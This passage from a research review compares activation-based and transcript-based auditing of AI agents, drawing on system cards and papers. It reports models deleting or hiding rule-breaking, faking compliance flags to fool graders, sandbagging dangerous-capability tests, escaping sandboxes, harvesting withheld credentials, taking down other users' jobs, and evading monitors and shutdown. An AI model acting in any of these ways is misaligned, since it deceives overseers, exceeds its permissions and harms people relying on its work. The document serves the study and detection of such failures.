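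Activations can also lead to false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. Activation probes gave better signals than transcripts but flagged some models that were not hiding any. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase.

### A good reconstruction can come from a false description

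Many of the details in NLA explanations are wrong. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general topics were correct about 64% of the time, compared with 24% for specific quotes or numbers.

Anyone with the transcript can catch these mistakes, but claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur at several tokens, which were more often true in their tests. But they could test this only on claims about the text.

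The training objective allows such errors because the reconstructor needs only enough clues to identify an activation, and false clues can be enough. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can pick out the right activation while wrongly describing what it does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more formal version of this claim. Suppose the verbaliser writes "honest" whenever it should write "deceptive" and vice versa, and the reconstructor has learned to undo the swap. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the explanations draws the wrong conclusion each time.

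Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend on exact wording. But this test might not catch a swap of meanings, because if an explanation used "honest" wrongly, the French translation would be just as wrong.

The warm start in plain English makes a complete swap unlikely, but it may also be part of why explanations sound plausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* explains that the verbaliser first learns from Claude's plausible-sounding guesses about what a model might be thinking on roughly 500,000 snippets of text. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA started from implausible claims instead. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as the standard version, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims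 plausible.

Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the explanations. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote short true accounts of what had happened, along with eight false versions of each that changed one or two claims. An LLM judge then tried to pick out the true account using the NLA's explanation of a single activation near the end of the conversation. The score s is the share of false accounts that the true one beats. To remove any clues in the accounts themselves, Denamganaï repeated the test with an explanation from an unrelated conversation, which gives s₀, and calculated

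gain = (s − s₀) ÷ (1 − s₀)

If s is 0.615 and s₀ is 0.56, the gain is (0.615 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 12.5%. The judge's gain from explanations was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the transcript instead. Explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. An auditor who used explanations to decide whether an agent had deleted a file or only listed it would be relying on the kind of detail they convey worst.

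One partial remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which an LLM judge rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to most other abilities. When they used these rewards throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, so claims about the model's thoughts may not be more accurate.

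### What to read, and where

Activations can contain information that a model fails to report even when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations from reading the text. Qwen did better with the explanations under nearly all of the 32 phrasings of each question. Recognising such traits probably helps a model predict the next word, but its training as an assistant may never have taught it to report them.

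But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when it just read the text. If a stronger model can read the transcripts, an NLA for a weaker model may add little about the text itself.

What an explanation reveals also depends heavily on which token it comes from. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a transcript in which an attacker's instructions follow a film review. The explanation from a token in the review described a quiz or writing prompt about a film. Only explanations from informative tokens mentioned the threat. Earlier work found that explanations from evenly spaced tokens in agents' transcripts mostly described the nearby text.

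Reading every token would avoid having to choose which ones to read, but an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, and agents often produce much longer ones.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens, so that one explanation could cover a whole passage. If a signal is present in only one of 16 tokens, averaging cuts it to a sixteenth of its strength. If it is present in all 16, it stays as strong while unrelated details tend to cancel out. Their experiments showed both effects:

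- In the word-game models, explanations mentioned the secret word mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Averaging over more tokens made the word harder to recover.
- In a set of clerical tasks, a required tool was broken, and Qwen sometimes made up a result without admitting it. Explanations from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to include phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging therefore helped until it covered more than that passage.

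The second result is promising for audits of language agents, since a false report that a task succeeded could do damage. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

The best layer also depends on the secret. For six of the secret words, activations from an early layer worked better than those from the layer the NLA was trained on. A version that read 28 layers at once recovered these words more often and did about as well or better on the other tests.

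Every test score rose during the first 100 training steps, but by step 500 some had fallen even though the reconstructions were still improving. A developer who relied on the FVE to decide when to stop training could end up with a worse auditing tool.

If an earlier version of the model exists, an auditor can also compare the activations of the two versions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the word-game models and recovered the secret word for most of them. Training the NLA further on such differences improved its results on models it had not seen.

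An NLA may miss some information whichever token or layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. A model may be unable to put the trigger into words, even if another interpretability tool can detect it. An NLA also describes only what an activation contains at one point, and can't show how the model computed that content or how it will use it.

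### Seeing the parts without the cause

An auditor often needs to know why a model did something. If a model repeats a user's false claim, it may have been misled or flattering the user, and the two problems need different fixes.

Denamganaï tested a simple case by putting hints in multiple-choice questions and rerunning the model without them to see which hints had changed its answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had changed the answer, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

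*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at the causes of a much wider range of behaviour. It introduced CHIVE, a system in which an agent finds unexpected behaviour in a model's answers and edits the prompt to discover what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small programming function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 answers after the agent changed them to "a" and "b".

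The researchers tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 could predict the results of such experiments. It read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It did this both with the transcript alone and with the help of an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle.

None of the three tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across the settings tried, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was the same with a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Tool outputs corrected some predictions but made others worse.

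The outputs almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's explanations explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools do better on models with planted secrets. In a word game, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. When the prompt causes a natural behaviour, the concept behind it doesn't stand out because it is already in the text. By the same reasoning, "reward model bias" stands out in an answer about recipes, and the thought of a safety test stands out in a conversation that never mentions one.

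The test is itself biased because it includes only behaviours whose causes researchers can confirm by editing a prompt. They could find those causes the same way, without an NLA. The tools would be most useful where no such experiment is possible, but nobody can measure their accuracy there.

The test also gives the predictor a hypothesis to judge, but many researchers value NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues therefore revisited four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to come up with a possible cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But people had already noticed those four behaviours. Auditors could still use an NLA to help find new ones by running it over many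 transcripts and looking for explanations that don't fit the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues consider this use valuable but did not test it.

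## What has each approach found in real language agents?

Nobody planted the failures that developers find in their own models, so these cases are a better guide to real use than model organisms are. Developers describe some of them in system cards, which are reports on a model's training, abilities and safety tests. None of the searches that found these failures was a controlled comparison of the two approaches, but it is often possible to tell what first drew attention to a failure, what the other approach then added, and how much harm the failure could do.

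### Found in outputs, explained by activations

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, automated behavioural tests showed that the model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

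The NLA, which turns activations into text, suggested that the model in this transcript had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that number when it wrote its answer. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception only at the answer itself, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive, although the transcript alone might suggest that it had. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result.

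Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The behavior was visible in the outputs, but its cause was unclear. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA's explanations had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

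The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user really spoke that language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples. Retraining the model without them would be a firmer test of whether they caused the behavior.

Murray and colleagues traced a habit to its training data using attributes written in words, so tracing one doesn't require activations. The NLA was still useful here because nothing in the visible prompt explained the behaviour.

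### Watching for named features during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search that begins with activations. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The search covered transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks:

1. The researchers listed concepts that worried them, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.
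2. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts, and the researchers used them to pick matching SAE features. They added other features that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
3. They regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% for a reference set.
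4. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about a liar.
5. The researchers filtered the remaining groups for concerning behaviour and read the worst ones.

The pipeline mixes the two approaches. The measurements come from inside the model, but people chose most of the features by their meaning in words. The pipeline can find a danger nobody has listed only if that danger happens to activate a feature on the list.

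The threshold also produces many false alarms. Each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the reference set. With 20 independent features, at least one would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of these transcripts, so the sorting matters as much as the features.

The card gives three examples of what the pipeline found:

- A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria.
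- Features for snooping and "security bypass" were active when the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found a way to run shell commands.
- A feature for guilt and shame was active when the model had to delete some files. A bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead.

The emptied files are the best argument for looking at activations, because the solution was valid and a judge reading the transcript might well have passed it. The researchers worried that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. In the other two examples, a judge could see what the model was doing from the commands themselves.

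In a separate review that used only text, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. In about 0.05% of episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. In about 0.2%, the model expanded its access after being blocked.

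This very open-ended search found serious behaviour without using activations. An LLM judge given a broad question can evidently recognise a break through a network barrier, even though another judge dismissed `git log` as routine. The card doesn't give similar rates for the feature monitoring, so we can't compare how much each method found.

### Thoughts about a grader

In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, Python or scripts, but it used a macro anyway. At the top of its script, it set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but the NLA's explanations did, with phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

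Someone who compared the script with the instructions could have caught both the macro and the false statement. The activations also pointed to a likely motive, to fool an automated check, but the researchers didn't test whether thoughts about a grader caused the model to add the line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar idea on Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The result suggests that an explanation can capture a belief that affects the model's behaviour,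 although the behaviour depended heavily on the exact prompt.

In another of Mythos Preview's training episodes, the task was to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model broke another test with its fix, so it deleted the file containing that test. It reasoned that removing a file was different from modifying one, and its final report didn't mention the deletion. The NLA's explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

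SAE features for rule-breaking were also active, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They suspect their SAEs were too small to have learned one. A monitor based on those features could therefore have missed grader awareness even if someone had put it on the list.

By the time Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, its researchers were looking for grader awareness by name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the researchers adapted the NLA measure of evaluation awareness to coding transcripts. They also had a language model judge whether the model under test was only aware of being graded or was considering how to exploit the grader.

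Thoughts of exploiting the grader appeared almost entirely in training environments that the researchers had already classified as easy to exploit. In these environments, grader awareness grew during training. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA, perhaps partly because it searched for something different: references to instructions that didn't exist. SAEs again failed to measure the concept, but simple probes broadly agreed with the NLA.

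The effects seem mild so far. When the researchers steered the model away from thoughts about graders, it was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests the training had encouraged these habits. The researchers saw no large increase in misbehaviour. They tested a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, so the results may not carry over fully.

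### How the serious incidents came to light

The worst incidents in the Mythos Preview card involved earlier versions of the model, mostly during use by Anthropic's own staff:

- In a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The researcher learned that it had succeeded from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. The model also posted details of its exploit on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.
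- The model searched the memory of running programs for credentials. In several cases, it obtained ones that staff had deliberately withheld.
- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it took down all similar jobs for every user, despite warnings to be careful.
- The model posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes.
- In a few cases, it broke a rule and then tried to hide this. After finding a way to edit files without permission, for example, it kept the changes out of the Git history.

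Before allowing internal use of a model, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to look for signs that the model could damage the company's systems. Teams from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of test, including behavioural audits and a replay of a week of real coding prompts. They found no evidence of a coherent hidden goal and recommended going ahead, though they noticed that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use, where Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents.

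One reason is that the worst behaviours were rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. The card's main behavioural audit included about 2,300 investigations. At a rate of one in a million, that many sessions would have only a 0.2% chance of including a cover-up. An audit deliberately creates tempting situations, so the real chance should be higher. But the auditing model had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, where these behaviours tended to occur.

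Starting from activations would have had the same problem. A feature can reveal a cover-up only if the model covers something up during the session, so a white-box search needs the same long and varied sessions as a black-box one.

An LLM judge also found a serious case from text alone, this time in the final version of Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, looking for refusals or deliberate underperformance. A researcher read the 20 full or partial transcripts that scored above a threshold. In one, the model had used administrator access to find the correct answers, then chosen a less accurate submission because a near-perfect score "would look suspicious". The judge didn't need activations because the model had written this in its reasoning.

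### What activations added to the serious cases

In one of the credential searches, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model reported that it didn't have the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

Features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure were active during this search. The NLA's explanations described an attempt to extract secrets. Neither tool clearly showed that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but both suggested that it represented its actions as risky. A careless agent may need a different fix from one that recognises a risk but continues anyway, and the commands alone don't show which kind of agent it is.

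Activations also helped distinguish an accident from an intentional act. In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared.

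This suggests that the model first saw the answer by accident. But the lack of a concerning feature is weak evidence, because the SAEs had also failed to show awareness of a grader. The cover-up itself was clear from the model's written reasoning.

The researchers then looked for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They cut real coding transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue them many times while steering it with directions for emotions and character traits. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

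The same pattern appeared without steering. Just before destructive actions, activation was higher than usual along directions for positive emotions and lower along those for negative emotions. The researchers had chosen which directions to test, but the effect of positive emotions surprised them, so a list of warning signs written in advance would probably not have included calm.

A strong warning feature can precede either misconduct or a refusal, so a monitor that uses features as alarms also has to check what the model does. In the credential search, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature often made the model stop and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered looking in memory. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a large increase led to refusal.

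Activations were less useful for explaining how training had changed these behaviours. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and the researchers couldn't trace the changes to particular representations. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for key phrases or commands worked better.

### What newer models have added

For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. The researchers again chose the probes' concepts in advance. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA on the concerning transcripts to look for differences between the model's activations and its stated reasoning.

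One of these transcripts contained the same kind of exploit as the copied fixes in SWE-bench. A coding agent found the reference solution in a repository's Git history, used it and left this out of its final report. A probe for boredom flagged the transcript. Nobody had expected that probe to catch this exploit, so the discovery was partly luck, but running many probes makes such discoveries more likely. The model's written reasoning also acknowledged the reference solution, so a text monitor set up to look for this exploit could have found it too.

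Monitoring of internal traffic continued to find many of the stranger incidents. In one, Mythos 5 got past a network filter by disguising the destination of its request. In another, the researchers accidentally started several agents in the same working directory, and the agents began shutting down each other's processes. Some launched decoy processes or disguised the names of their own processes to avoid being shut down. Testing one agent at a time would not have created this situation.

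Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes more cases that internal monitoring caught. The model worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

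An outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic's own testing had not prevented. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI also relies heavily on monitoring. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the drop in flags is difficult to interpret. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's,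 the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour.

According to Transformer, Apollo tested Astra, found more evaluation awareness, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that if the model hid its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* adds that the model can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

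Anthropic's early review of Mythos Preview found that the model was substantially better at reasoning without writing anything down. If models do more of their thinking this way, reading only their text can still reveal harmful actions but will give less evidence of the motives and plans behind them.

### Who noticed what first

The table lists the main cases. Anthropic rated the severity of the last case. The other ratings are rough judgements based on how far the harm could spread and how easily someone could reverse it.

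| Failure | What raised the first flag | What the other approach added | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 misreports a tool's result | Behavioural test | Activations pointed to an answer worked out earlier | Low in this case |
| Opus 4.6 switches into Russian | Outputs | Activations led to faulty training data | Low |
| Mythos Preview empties files it can't delete | Feature for guilt and shame | The transcript showed that a tool was missing | Low |
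| Mythos Preview falsely states that it used no macro | Activations, for the motive | The script showed the macro and the false statement | Moderate |
| Mythos Preview escapes a sandbox and publishes the exploit | Behavioural test and an email | No finding reported | High |
| Mythos Preview searches memory for credentials | Monitored internal use | Features showed awareness of risk | High |
| Mythos Preview hides rule-breaking | Monitored internal use | Activations suggested awareness and, in one case, an accidental start | High |
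| Mythos Preview takes down other users' jobs | Internal use | No finding reported | Moderate |
| Mythos 5 copies a reference solution | Probe for boredom | Written reasoning acknowledged the solution | Moderate |
| Mythos 5 agents shut down each other's processes | Monitoring of internal traffic | No finding reported | Moderate |
| Mythos 5.1 reads files outside its sandbox | External partner | No finding reported | Low |

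People or ordinary monitoring detected all three high-severity failures first. White-box tools were first only for milder failures, although they helped explain two of the high-severity ones.

But this doesn't show that monitoring activations is worse at finding dangerous failures. Anthropic mainly used its feature monitoring on training transcripts, while the worst incidents happened on computers with real files, networks and credentials. If the company had monitored the same features across all internal use, it might have flagged some of those incidents first that way. A better text monitor might also have caught the failures that features found.

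### What the developers don't publish

The developers choose which cases to describe, and they have an interest in how their models appear. Anthropic presents its flagged training episodes as a few examples out of many, so readers can't tell from them how often the pipeline works. Many of the white-box studies began with transcripts that another method had flagged. These studies can show that activations help explain a failure, but not that researchers would have found the failure by examining activations.

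Outside reviewers can check some of the reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment section for Mythos 5 with internal discussions. The model judged the draft fair but wrote that it didn't cover every issue found and fixed during development. This review is a useful check on the text, but it isn't independent because the company's own model did it.

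The developers use both approaches at once and don't publish what resources each one took or what it missed. Staff time is especially important because people read the flagged transcripts in both kinds of search. A probe may need little compute but still take up a lot of staff time if it flags thousands of harmless episodes.

Even the overlap between methods would be informative. Suppose that a text monitor and a white-box monitor search the same transcripts separately. One finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. If the methods are independent, an estimate of the total is

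30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

Together, the monitors have found 40 different failures, so about 20 remain. If the same failures tend to be easy for both methods to find, the true number remaining will be higher.
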